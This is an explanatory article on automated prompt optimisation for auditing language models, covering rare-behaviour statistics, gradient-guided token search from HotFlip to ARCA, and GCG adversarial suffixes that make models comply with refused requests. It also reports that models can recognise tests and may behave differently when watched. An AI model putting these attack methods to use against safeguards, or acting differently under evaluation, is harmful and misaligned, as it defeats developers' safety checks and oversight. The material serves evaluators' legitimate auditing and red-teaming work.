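# Optimising prompts to find rare model behaviours: ARCA and universal adversarial suffixes

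## Why ordinary testing misses rare behaviour

Prompt optimisation is the automated search for an input that makes a language model produce a chosen output or kind of output. Evaluators use it to look for behaviour that developers tried to train out of a model and that ordinary tests miss, such as abusive replies or the release of private information. The evaluator defines a target behaviour, and a program repeatedly proposes, scores and alters prompts. A successful search produces a prompt that anyone with access to the same model can run. The best-known methods are ARCA and Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), both from 2023. Such methods are useful partly because of how language models produce text and partly because small samples can easily miss rare behaviour.

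### How a model produces an answer

A language model's input and output are sequences of tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. Given any sequence, the model computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. To generate an answer, a program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

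Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same prompt always yields the same answer. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the answers vary. Suppose that after "The sky this morning is" a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.6, "grey" 0.3999 and "purple" 0.0001. Greedy decoding always writes "blue", while sampling writes "purple" about once in 10,000 attempts. Somebody who tries the prompt twenty times will almost certainly not see "purple", and will probably conclude that the model never writes it.

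*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) calls this quantity the elicitation probability of a prompt, meaning the probability that an output sampled for that prompt shows the target behaviour. In the "purple" example, it is 0.0001. Under greedy decoding it can only be 0 or 1, because each prompt has a single output.

Developers first train a chat model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then fine-tune it, continuing the training on a smaller set of examples and ratings so that the model answers helpfully and declines certain requests. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) observed in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* that this works at least on the surface, since public chatbots refuse obviously inappropriate requests when users make them directly. But fine-tuning makes a refusal the likely answer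 to the kinds of request that the developers thought of, and leaves the other answers in place at lower probability. More generally, as Wu and Hilton (2024) explained in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, training optimises performance on samples from a training distribution. A model can perform well on those samples and still respond very badly to inputs that the distribution hardly ever contains.

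An evaluator's options for dealing with this depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. With these, an evaluator can compute the exact probability of any output, as well as gradients, which measure how a small change in the input would raise or lower that probability. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the replies.

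### The problem of scale

According to Jones and colleagues, evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A behaviour too rare to appear in testing can therefore still occur in use.

Let *p* be the probability that a query from ordinary use produces the target behaviour. In *n* independent queries, the probability that the behaviour never occurs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the expected number of occurrences is *n* × *p*. If the behaviour has a rate of one in 100,000, a test of 1,000 queries will miss it with probability 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. In a million queries, it should occur about ten times, and the chance that it never occurs is roughly one in 22,000.

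| True rate | Chance that a 1,000-query test shows no failure | Expected failures in a million queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.9% | 1 |

An evaluator who sees no failures in testing has to work out which failure rates are still plausible. If the true rate were 0.3%, a run of 1,000 trials would have about a 5% chance of producing no failures. After a clean run of that length, the evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate just under that bound would still mean close to 3,000 failures in a million queries. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

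Rates of this size occur in practice. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) measured misbehaviour in samples of ChatGPT traffic at OpenAI, using another model to judge each reply. For GPT-5.4, they found disallowed content about extremism in 4.6 of every 100,000 replies and about self-harm in 3.7. More than 95% of random samples of 1,000 replies would contain no disallowed content about extremism.

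The same study took real conversations with an earlier model, regenerated the last reply with the new model, and audited the results. The researchers also checked whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any wholly new kind of misbehaviour in actual use. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample. With about 700,000 replies from actual use, and allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out only those with a rate above roughly 0.003%, or one in 35,000. They noted that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

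All of these calculations optimistically assume that the test queries are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the queries in use, and that the judge recognises every failure. Fifty rewordings of each of twenty requests, for example, are not 1,000 independent trials. Standard safety tests also differ from ordinary traffic because evaluators choose the prompts for their difficulty, and models can often recognise that they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts as tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of transcripts from every traditional evaluation as tests, compared with 5.38% of transcripts from production. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, finding no failures in that test does not bound the failure rate in use.

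A test result also holds only for the version of the model tested. *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, gives an example. Before a late stage of reinforcement learning, the small open model OLMo 2 1B refused one harmful request in all 50,000 samples. After that stage, it complied about once in 100 samples.

Better test sets would fix some of this, but they would still be much smaller than a deployment. Jones and colleagues point out that even if test queries and real queries come from exactly the same distribution, a deployment several orders of magnitude larger than the test will contain failures that the test did not. They propose forecasting the deployment's risk from the elicitation probabilities in the small test.

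### Rare draws and rare prompts

Two models can have the same overall rate of a behaviour, one in 100,000, for different reasons. In model A, every query has a one in 100,000 chance of producing the behaviour. In model B, one query in 100,000 produces it every time, and the rest never do. A test that sends 1,000 queries once each will miss the behaviour in either model 99% of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator samples 100 answers to each of the 1,000 queries. This gives 100,000 answers from model A, and the probability of catching a failure rises to about 63%. The extra samples don't help with model B, because the test still contains only 1,000 different prompts and there is still a 99% chance that the bad prompt is not among them.

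Real models show both patterns, and mixtures of them. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that safety tests concentrate on which inputs cause harm and neglect the randomness of the outputs. Its method estimates probabilities on the order of one in 10,000 for harmful answers to a single fixed query. Goodfire found a similar rate in a small Llama model it had fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. About one in 10,000 of the model's answers to an unrelated question about a marriage was harmful. For queries that differ in risk, Jones and colleagues write the chance of at least one failure in *n* queries as 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ), where each *p* is the elicitation probability of one query. Either many tiny values or one large value can produce a serious risk. Jones and colleagues found that much of the risk in a deployment often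 comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so prompts like model B's are the ones worth searching for.

### Accident and intent

Goodfire writes that rare behaviours missed in testing "end up being found after deployment by bewildered users or delighted jailbreakers". Users triggering a behaviour by accident and jailbreakers triggering it deliberately are separate concerns, and an evaluator who confuses them will misread the results of a search.

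Some users get harmful answers without seeking them. Goodfire lists one incident in which a student wanted help with homework and Google's chatbot Gemini told the student to die. The important measure for such accidents is their total number, which is the rate multiplied by the volume of use. A prompt that people almost never type adds almost nothing to this total, however bad the answer.

When someone looks for a failure on purpose, it no longer matters how rarely other people would type the prompt that triggers it. Once they find such a prompt, they can use it every day and share it, so an input with a negligible probability in ordinary traffic becomes common. Accidental harm depends on the average elicitation probability over the prompts people actually send, while deliberate harm depends on something closer to the maximum over all the prompts a person could find and send. The average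 can be tiny even when the maximum is close to 1. Wu and Hilton say they study very rare outputs because a change in the input distribution can make them much more likely, especially when an adversary chooses the change.

A new application, group of users or tool can bring in prompts that were previously rare, without anyone meaning harm. *PosteriorBench* (2026) also observes that deployed models receive more inputs than tests contain, and more varied ones. So a strange prompt that nobody sends today is weak evidence about accidents today, but slightly better evidence about accidents after people start using the model differently.

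### Sampling prompts and optimising them

The direct way to look for a behaviour is to sample. The evaluator picks a distribution of prompts, such as past conversations or another model's output, runs a random sample of them and counts the failures. The great merit of this approach is that the count divided by the number of samples estimates the failure rate under that distribution. Its drawback, shown in the table above, is the number of samples that rare behaviours require. Wu and Hilton point out that when the true probability is well below 1/*n*, the estimate from *n* samples is almost always zero, whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. To measure probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, they ran 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random inputs of each kind through each of their test models. This was feasible because those models had no more than four layers.

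Brute force also covers little of the space of possible prompts. The models in that study have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 5 × 10⁹³ different twenty-token prompts. Most are gibberish, but a model will respond to gibberish too, and no practical amount of random sampling would find one particular string.

Optimisation starts from a prompt and improves it. Take the harmless target from before, and suppose the current prompt gives "purple" a probability of one in 10 million. Replacing one token of the prompt raises this to one in a million. A thousand sampled answers would very probably contain no "purple" in either case, so counting failures would not distinguish the two prompts. A program that computes the probability directly detects the tenfold increase and keeps the new token. If enough such steps succeed, "purple" becomes the most probable next token, and greedy decoding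 then produces it every time. The search works because the probability gives it a graded score to improve long before the behaviour first occurs. Methods with only black-box access have to get such a score another way, for instance from a judge that grades the replies.

Using an optimiser to find failures doesn't show how common they are. When a sampler finds three failures in a million draws, those counts give an estimate of the failure rate. An optimiser searches for failing prompts, so the number of prompts it tries before finding three has no simple relation to how often people would send those three. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) explains that automated search recovers extreme failures by shifting the distribution towards prompts that cause them, and so can't establish how probable the failures are under an independently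 chosen distribution. Some methods try to both find extreme failures and estimate their probability, but they need extra machinery.

*Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization* (Jones, Dragan and colleagues, 2023) introduced ARCA (Autoregressive Randomized Coordinate Ascent), which searches for a prompt and an output together. The pair must match the target behaviour, and the model must produce that output from the prompt under greedy decoding. One target was a French prompt that the model continues in English. GCG, the method of Zou and colleagues, searches for an adversarial suffix, a string of tokens added after a request. In its universal form, GCG searches for one suffix that makes a model begin to comply with many different requests it would otherwise refuse. Both methods use gradients to choose which tokens to try next, so the search requires white-box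 access.

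## How gradients guide a search over tokens

Using gradients to choose replacement tokens predates ARCA and GCG. Researchers developed the technique between 2017 and 2020, first to cause errors in text classifiers and then to extract facts that language models had learned.

### Why the search is hard

A program that attacks an image classifier can brighten a pixel slightly and, if the score rises, brighten it further. Text can't be changed this gradually, because no token lies a hundredth of the way from "blue" to "grey". *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2021) reports that attacks on text had been less effective as a result. Attacks on image classifiers could reduce accuracy to zero on almost every task, while the best earlier attack on BERT, a small early language model, had cut its accuracy at sorting news articles from 94.2%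 to 10.6%.

Trying every possible replacement and keeping the best doesn't require small steps, but it takes too long. With the 48,262-token vocabulary mentioned earlier, a prompt of twenty tokens has about 965,000 single-token replacements. Testing each one exactly takes a forward pass, which is one run of the model on the changed text. At 1,000 passes a second, choosing a single replacement would take sixteen minutes, and a search of 500 replacements would take more than five days.

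Good prompts are also sparse, as Jones and colleagues noted, so a search that starts from random tokens usually starts far from one.

The usual strategy is coordinate ascent. The program holds every token but one fixed, looks for the best replacement for that one, and then moves to another position. It cycles through the prompt until the target behaviour appears or it reaches a step limit. This reduces an enormous search to a series of smaller ones, but it can get stuck at a local optimum, a prompt that no single replacement improves. Suppose the target is still the word "purple", and that adding "royal" and "robe" together would make it likely, while adding either word alone makes it slightly less likely. A program that changes one token at a time and accepts only improvements will never reach the pair.

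### One step of the search

A gradient makes each of those smaller searches feasible. A language model first looks up each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the model. A table lookup can't be differentiated, but the same operation can be written as a multiplication. A one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in question and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying it by the embedding matrix, which has one row per token, gives that token's embedding. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that this equivalence makes the gradient available.

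The program now runs the model forward once to compute the score, for instance the log-probability of the answer "purple". It then runs a backward pass, which works back through the model's layers to find how the score depends on the input. For each position in the prompt this gives a gradient *g*, which points in the direction in embedding space where the score rises fastest and measures how steeply it rises. If the current token has embedding *e*ₐ and a possible replacement has embedding *e*ᵦ, the estimated gain from the swap is

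(*e*ᵦ − *e*ₐ) · *g*

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The term *e*ₐ · *g* is the same for every replacement, so the program can rank the whole vocabulary by *e*ᵦ · *g* alone. These numbers are also the entries of the gradient with respect to the one-hot vector, which is why some papers describe the method in terms of one-hot vectors and others in terms of embeddings. A single matrix multiplication produces all of them.

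The program uses the estimates only to shortlist the *k* highest-ranked tokens. It then runs the model on each of the *k* changed prompts and keeps the one with the best true score. It computes a new gradient for that prompt and repeats the process. If a method minimises a loss instead of maximising a score, only the signs change.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the current token's embedding is (0, 0), and the gradient is (2, −1). The estimated gain from replacing the current token with token A, whose embedding is (1, 0), is 1 × 2 + 0 × (−1) = 2.

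| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated gain | Exact gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.3 |
| B | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.9 |
| C | (0, 1) | −1 | −0.5 |

With a shortlist of two, the program tests A and B, finds gains of 0.3 and 0.9, and chooses B. It doesn't run a forward pass on C. If it had simply taken the top-ranked token, A, it would have made a third of the progress. So the ranking doesn't need to put the best token first, as long as a good one is on the shortlist. With 48,262 tokens and a shortlist of 100, the program runs exact tests on about 0.2% of the vocabulary.

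### Why the estimates go wrong

The estimate for A was 2, but the actual value was 0.3. Errors like this come from predicting the score far from the current embedding with a slope that describes it only very close by.

Suppose that on the straight line from the current token to A, the gain is 2*t* − 1.7*t*², where *t* is the fraction of the distance covered. The slope at the start is 2, matching the gradient. After a twentieth of the distance, the linear estimate is 0.1 and the true gain is 0.096. The gain peaks at about 0.59 when *t* is 0.59, then falls to 0.3 at A. A text attack can't stop near the peak, as an image attack could, because it has to either go all the way to A or keep the current token.

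For short steps, the error of a linear estimate grows roughly with the square of the distance, and two tokens are rarely close together. The ranking is biased towards distant tokens, because a replacement twice as far away in the same promising direction gets twice the estimated gain, even though its estimate is less reliable. Changing one token also changes how the model processes the others, which adds curvature. Jones and colleagues conjecture that this loss of accuracy with distance is one reason ARCA does better when it averages gradients taken at several randomly chosen tokens.

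### From flipped letters to prompts

The first-order ranking comes from Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*. They attacked a classifier that reads news articles character by character and sorts them into four subjects. Changing the last letter of one word in a story about the township of Soweto changed the predicted subject from "World", with 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", with 95%.

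HotFlip estimates the effect of every possible character swap from one forward and one backward pass. To combine several swaps, it uses a beam search, which keeps a few of the most promising partial solutions at each stage. It scores a sequence of swaps by adding up their estimated gains, with a new gradient after each swap, but doesn't calculate the exact effects of a shortlist of swaps. Finding ten swaps in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70 symbols and a beam of ten, takes about 100 passes in each direction. Testing every option exactly would take about 1.4 million passes.

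The rough estimates were good enough for this purpose. Even when Ebrahimi and colleagues counted only mistakes that the classifier made with 90% confidence, the attack succeeded on more than 90% of articles. Human readers' median accuracy fell only from 87.5% to 85.7% on the altered articles. The search was also fast enough to use during training. Training on flipped texts reduced the attack's success rate from 98% to 69%, though the classifier was still easy to fool.

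Fooling the classifier by swapping whole words was much harder. A swap easily changes a sentence's meaning, so the researchers allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and ruled out several other kinds of change. Under these rules, one or two swaps succeeded for 41 reviews, 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. A gradient can only rank the replacements that the rules allow, and few of those worked here.

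HotFlip looks for a separate change to each text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for one short string that would cause a chosen error when added to any text in a dataset. They called such a string a universal trigger. Their search minimises the average loss for the chosen error over many inputs:

minimise over triggers: the average, over inputs *x*, of loss(chosen error, model's answer to trigger + *x*)

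The search starts with a filler word such as "the", repeated to the desired length. The program adds this trigger to a batch of examples, averages their gradients, and uses the result to rank the vocabulary for each position in the trigger. Then it works from left to right, testing the top candidates at each position by their actual loss on the batch. HotFlip lacked this check. Most of the experiments used 20 to 40 candidates, and those on GPT-2, a text generator, used 100. Wallace and colleagues found that considering more candidates greatly improved the results. Keeping more versions of the trigger at each step (a wider beam) helped considerably against models that answer questions about a passage, but hardly at all against classifiers.

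With any method that swaps tokens, the model's tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, may divide the finished text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. A string that works as a list of tokens may then fail when somebody types it. Wallace and colleagues therefore converted each new trigger to text and back, and found that the problem rarely mattered for triggers of three to six tokens.

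Very short triggers had large effects. Adding three words to the start of positive film reviews cut one classifier's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. The researchers had banned opinion words because the search would otherwise have returned an obvious one. On another task, a model decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Adding a single word made the model answer "contradiction" for 99.43% of the pairs in which the second sentence followed from the first.

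The triggers also exposed a flaw in the sentence-pair dataset that the models had picked up. For that task, the search mostly found words that appeared unusually often with the corresponding label in the training data. When the researchers added the words most associated with "contradiction" without searching, accuracy fell below 4% on pairs where the second sentence followed from the first. The question-answering triggers were harder to explain, because strings built from statistically associated words worked far less well than the optimised ones.

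The experiment closest to later audits used GPT-2, which writes free text instead of choosing a label. Wallace and colleagues wanted to know if a trigger could make it produce racist text regardless of what the user wrote. No single sentence would naturally follow every input, so they optimised for racist content in general, using about thirty example statements they had written. The search returned a nonsensical string of six tokens. With that string as the prompt, 63 of 100 sampled continuations contained explicitly racist statements.

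Wallace and colleagues also restarted some searches from several random triggers and reached similar losses each time, which suggests that many effective triggers existed. Results for other targets depend much more on the starting point. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for texts that strongly activate a particular feature inside a language model, prompts optimised in parallel often finished with drastically different results. For a target like that, one failed run is weak evidence that another starting prompt would also fail.

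The same procedure can reveal abilities as well as errors. *AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used it on BERT and RoBERTa, two models trained to fill in blanks in sentences, to find out what they had already learned, without further training. AutoPrompt adds a few shared tokens to every example and adjusts them so that the model fills the blank correctly as often as possible. At each step it picks one of the added tokens, uses a gradient to rank the vocabulary as replacements, and tests the top *k*. The ranking takes about as much compute as one forward and one backward pass, and the tests take *k* forward passes.

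Shin and colleagues chose candidates on one batch of examples and tested them on another, then used separate data to pick the best prompt from the whole search. This reduced the risk of choosing a prompt that worked only on the examples used to find it. With these prompts, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand. On a test of factual knowledge, BERT's top answer was correct 43.3% of the time, up from 34.1% with the best earlier single prompts. The researchers had excluded proper nouns and any token that appeared as an answer in the training data, to stop the search from putting common answers into the prompt.

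AutoPrompt also describes its method as sometimes brittle, because it searches greedily through a very large space. On two further tasks, neither its prompts nor handwritten ones did much better than chance. The paper does not conclude that BERT lacked the relevant knowledge, since prompting gives only a lower bound on what a model knows.

Like AutoPrompt, GCG combines ranking with exact testing, but it compares replacements at all positions in the same step instead of choosing one position in advance.

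### Searching between tokens

Other methods avoid jumps between tokens during the search. They treat the prompt as continuous, improve it in small steps, and convert it back into tokens afterwards. This is called a continuous relaxation because it temporarily relaxes the rule that every position must hold a real token.

Guo and colleagues took this approach in GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack). Each position in the text holds a probability for every token in the vocabulary, rather than a single token. The method feeds the model the average of all token embeddings at each position, weighted by those probabilities. A position that is 60% "blue" and 40% "grey" gets an embedding 60% of the way from "grey" to "blue". Ordinary gradient descent can then adjust all the probabilities at once.

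Without a constraint, such a search could end with mixtures that resemble no token. GBDA discourages this with Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise to the scores that determine the probabilities, then sharpens the resulting probabilities. A temperature setting controls the sharpening, and as it approaches zero, nearly all the weight at each position falls on one token. The search can also optimise for any other goal that has a gradient, and Guo and colleagues added terms that reward fluent text and similarity to the original.

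GBDA can still lose some of the gain at the end, when it replaces the mixtures with real tokens. In the invented example, it can reach a gain of 0.59 at the best point on the line to A, which is a mixture of 59% A and 41% the current token. But only the ends of the line are real tokens, and their gains are 0.3 for A and 0 for the current token. In a longer prompt, this happens at many positions at once, and each replacement changes the input that the other tokens depended on.

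Guo and colleagues acknowledge that texts drawn from the final probabilities may fail even when the relaxed loss is low, so they draw several and test each one until one succeeds or they reach a fixed limit. Methods descended from HotFlip use exact tests to decide every step, but GBDA uses them only at the end, so the results don't guide its search.

This was enough for classifiers. GBDA reduced accuracy below 10% in almost every case, and lowered BERT's accuracy on the news task from 95.1% to 2.5%. But a classifier has only a few possible answers, and any wrong one counts as a success for the attack. GBDA mostly failed when Jones and colleagues used it to find prompts that make a language model write one particular text.

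*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PEZ, which uses real tokens at every step. The simplest way to do that is to take a small step in embedding space and round to the nearest token each time. Wallace and colleagues had tried this simple method and found it slower than ranking the vocabulary. If the steps are small compared with the gaps between tokens, rounding returns to the same token each time.

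PEZ instead keeps two versions of the prompt, one continuous and one made of real tokens. At each step it rounds the continuous version to the nearest tokens, computes the gradient there, and applies the update to the continuous version. Small updates can then add up until the nearest token changes. In the invented example, with steps of 0.1 towards A, rounding after every step would never leave the starting token, while PEZ would switch to A on the sixth step. But the slope at A is negative, so PEZ would then start moving back towards the worse token. It therefore helps to record the best prompt found during the run. *Prompt Recovery for Image Generation Models* (2024) ran PEZ for 3,000 steps per image and kept the highest-scoring result.

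Wen and colleagues also measured how much accuracy is lost when prompts are restricted to real tokens, using GPT-2 Large to classify the sentiment of film reviews. With no optimised prompt, its accuracy was 80.8%. A soft prompt, made of continuous embeddings that need not match any token, raised this to 93.35%. PEZ and two other methods restricted to real tokens each reached about 88%, keeping a little over half of the improvement. Rounding a finished soft prompt to real tokens does worse still, and Wen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it strongly degrades performance.

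This gap matters to an evaluator because users type text and can't enter a soft prompt. If a behaviour appears only for embeddings that lie between tokens, the search hasn't yet found a failure that a user could trigger.

Researchers still use both methods as baselines. *AdaBoosting Text Prompts for Vision-Language Models* (2026) adapted PEZ to image classification, and *SPARTA* (2025) adapted GBDA to models that mark the part of an image a text describes. Choosing good settings for GBDA in that study took about 31 hours on 24 A100 graphics processors.

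## ARCA: searching over the prompt and the output together

HotFlip, AutoPrompt and most of the other methods described so far start from an answer the evaluator has already chosen, such as a wrong label or the missing word in a sentence. In an audit, the evaluator often knows only the kind of reply to look for, such as an abusive reply to a polite question. The wording the model comes closest to producing may be one that nobody would guess, so ARCA searches over the tokens of the prompt and the reply together.

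### The problem and its relaxation

Jones and colleagues state the search as an optimisation problem. Let *x* be a prompt of *m* tokens and *o* an output of *n* tokens, where the evaluator fixes both lengths in advance. Let *f*(*x*) be the *n* tokens that the model writes after *x* under greedy decoding. The evaluator also supplies an auditing objective *φ*(*x*, *o*), a score that is high when the pair matches the target behaviour. The task is to

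maximise *φ*(*x*, *o*) over all prompts *x* and outputs *o*, subject to *f*(*x*) = *o*

Without the constraint, the program could pair any polite prompt with an insult as *o* and get a perfect score for an output the model would never produce.

Keeping *o* as a separate variable lets the search put a promising token into the output first and then adjust the prompt until the model produces it. Since the prompt determines the greedy output, one could instead maximise *φ*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) over prompts alone. The score would often stay flat, though, because many single-token changes to a prompt leave the greedy output unchanged or turn it into something just as far from the target. Jones and colleagues expect the separate variable to matter most for rare behaviours, where changes to the prompt alone give the search little information.

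The constraint itself is also all-or-nothing. A pair satisfies it or doesn't, and no gradient shows how close a failing pair came. ARCA therefore replaces the constraint with a reward for outputs that the model finds probable:

maximise *φ*(*x*, *o*) + *λ* log *p*(*o* | *x*)

Here *p*(*o* | *x*) is the probability of the whole output given the prompt, and *λ* is a weight that the evaluator sets. If *λ* is too small, the search finds pairs that match the behaviour but whose output the model wouldn't produce from that prompt, while too large a value leads it to pairs with likely outputs that don't match the behaviour.

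If *p*(*o* | *x*) is above 0.5, the original constraint *f*(*x*) = *o* must hold. This probability is a product of token probabilities, none of which exceeds 1, so none can be smaller than the product. Every token of *o* therefore has a probability above 0.5 at its step, which makes it the most likely token there, and greedy decoding picks it.

When an output's probability is below 0.5, that probability alone doesn't determine whether greedy decoding produces the output. If an output has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.4 at its step against 0.3 for the strongest rival, its total probability is only 0.064, yet greedy decoding produces it. But greedy decoding never produces an output whose first token has a probability of 0.45 against a rival's 0.55, even if the later tokens are certain and the total probability is therefore 0.45. Jones and colleagues found that the constraint *f*(*x*)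 = *o* often held at probabilities much smaller than 0.5. ARCA uses log *p*(*o* | *x*) to guide the search and checks the constraint directly before it returns a pair.

The constraint doesn't guarantee that the output is likely when replies are sampled. In the same example, the three-token output appears every time under greedy decoding, but a product that samples its replies at the model's own probabilities would produce it in about 6% of attempts.

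### Turning a behaviour into a score

The simplest auditing objective equals 1 if the output *o* matches one particular target *o*\* and 0 otherwise, so the search holds the output fixed and varies only the prompt. Jones and colleagues call this reversing the model. Language models tend to repeat what they have just read, so a prompt full of the target word will often produce it. To rule out this trivial solution, they banned any overlap between the prompt's tokens and the output's, including close variants that differ only in capitals or in a last letter.

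For a harmless prompt with a toxic output, the wording of the output is open. Let *t*(*v*) be the probability, according to a toxicity classifier, that the token *v* is toxic when it stands alone. The objective adds up one term for each token:

*φ*(*x*, *o*) = Σ log(1 − *t*(*x*ᵢ)) + Σ log *t*(*o*ᵢ)

The program can compute *t* for the whole vocabulary before the search begins, so scoring a candidate takes almost no computation. Jones and colleagues settled for this crude token-by-token score because when they used a neural classifier instead, the search found texts that fooled it.

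Jones and colleagues counted a pair as a success if every prompt token had a toxicity below 0.01 and at least one output token had a toxicity above 0.5. An output token with a toxicity of 0.001 contributes log 0.001, or −6.9, to the search objective, so the objective favours outputs in which every word is offensive, while the success criterion requires only one. An ordinary sentence containing a single insult therefore meets the criterion but scores badly in the search, and a threat made entirely of everyday words fails both. The prompt threshold has a similar weakness, because harmless words can add up to an insinuation. Some of the published prompts about celebrities already hint at wrongdoing, though the researchers were looking for harmless prompts.

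The objective for a French prompt with an English output has the same form. It uses fastText, a language-identification program, to score each token as French or English. A pair succeeds if the prompt's tokens average more than 0.5 for French and the output's tokens average more than 0.5 for English. For example, GPT-2 continued "est chef tenant" with "in the city" and "lieu latitude faire" with "to the people".

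These results are less surprising than they look, because "chef", "tenant", "lieu" and "latitude", which recur throughout the published French prompts, are also English words. A model that continues them in English may not be switching language. One of the German prompts is "bis albeit", and "albeit" isn't German. A search exploits whatever its objective fails to measure, and an objective that scores one token at a time doesn't distinguish French from English words with a French spelling.

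If *φ* captures the behaviour, a developer could also use it to filter live outputs, blocking any that score too high. Jones and colleagues argue that such a filter would also block acceptable text that scores high by mistake, which can fall hardest on particular groups of people, whereas a false alarm in an audit does little harm. Filtering also slows every reply, and a model that steers a robot may not be able to withhold an instruction. An audit can reveal a kind of failure from a few examples, even if *φ* recognises it only some of the time, but a filter would let through every case that *φ* missed.

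### Deriving the update

ARCA uses coordinate ascent. Suppose it is about to replace the output token at position *i*. Write *o*₍before₎ for the output tokens before that position and *o*₍after₎ for those after it. The score of a candidate *v* is

*s*(*v*) = *φ*(*x*, *o* with *v* at position *i*) + *λ* log *p*(*o*₍before₎, *v*, *o*₍after₎ | *x*)

Computing this exactly for the whole vocabulary would be too slow, but the chain rule of probability splits the second term into three:

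log *p*(*o*₍before₎ | *x*) + log *p*(*v* | *x*, *o*₍before₎) + log *p*(*o*₍after₎ | *x*, *o*₍before₎, *v*)

The part for the earlier tokens is the same for every candidate. The middle part is the model's next-token prediction at position *i*, and a single forward pass gives it exactly for every token in the vocabulary. Jones and colleagues call these two parts the autoregressive term. Only the last part, the probability of the later tokens, would require a separate run for each candidate, because *v* is then part of the model's input. ARCA approximates that part with gradients, along with *φ* where it can't look *φ* up in advance.

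Older methods approximate the whole score with one gradient, which loses essential information for an output token. The token at position *i* affects the probability of the output in two ways. The model has to predict it from the tokens before it, and then takes it as input to predict the tokens after it. The gradient with respect to the token's embedding measures only the second effect, so it leaves out how likely the model was to produce that token.

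No token follows the last output token, so the model never takes it as input when computing the probability of the output. The probability therefore doesn't depend on that token's embedding, and the gradient of log *p*(*o* | *x*) with respect to that embedding is exactly zero. The estimated gain, (*e*ᵦ − *e*ₐ) · *g*, is then zero for every replacement, so all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary tie and only *φ* can distinguish them. If the evaluator wants a one-token output, the last token is the whole output, and an older method gets no information from the model about which output to try.

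An invented example shows what happens earlier in the output. The prompt is "The curtains in the hall were", the output has two tokens, and the second is currently "purple". The program is choosing the first token, and *φ* is the same for all three candidates.

| Candidate | Probability that the model writes it | Probability of "purple" after it | Sum of the two logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| deep | 0.01 | 0.05 | −7.6 |
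| royal | 0.00001 | 0.3 | −12.7 |
| white | 0.2 | 0.000001 | −15.4 |

Even if the gradient estimated the third column perfectly, ranking by that column alone would put "royal" first, a word the model would hardly ever write there. Ranking by the second column alone would put "white" first, which makes "purple" almost impossible. Ranking by the sum of the two columns puts "deep" first, and "deep" makes the whole output more than a hundred times as probable as "royal" does.

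ARCA also estimates the last part of the score differently from HotFlip and its successors, which take the gradient at the current token. ARCA draws tokens *v*₁, …, *v*ₖ at random from the vocabulary, computes the gradient with each one at position *i*, and averages the results. It then ranks candidates by the dot product of their embeddings with this average gradient, as HotFlip does with a single gradient. It computes all *k* gradients in one batched backward pass.

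The curve from the previous section shows why this can help. From the current token to token A, the gain was 2*t* − 1.7*t*², so the slope is 2 at the start and −1.4 at A. A linear estimate from the start alone predicted a gain of 2, while the average of the two slopes is 0.3, the true gain. The match is exact only because the curve is a parabola and one of the slopes is taken at A, whereas ARCA uses random tokens. Still, averaging slopes from several places can estimate the gain from a long jump better than using the slope at one end. Jones and colleagues conjecture that averaging also helps by making the estimate less noisy.

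The update for a prompt token is simpler because the model doesn't have to generate the prompt. There is no autoregressive term, so ARCA ranks candidate tokens using only the averaged gradients.

ARCA starts from a random prompt and a random output. It goes through the prompt's positions one by one and then through the output's. At each position, it ranks the vocabulary, computes the exact score of the top candidates and keeps the best one. It can keep the old token only if that token is among those candidates, so a step can lower the score, which may sometimes help the search escape a local optimum. After every replacement, ARCA checks whether *f*(*x*) = *o* and whether *φ* exceeds a threshold, and it stops when both are true.

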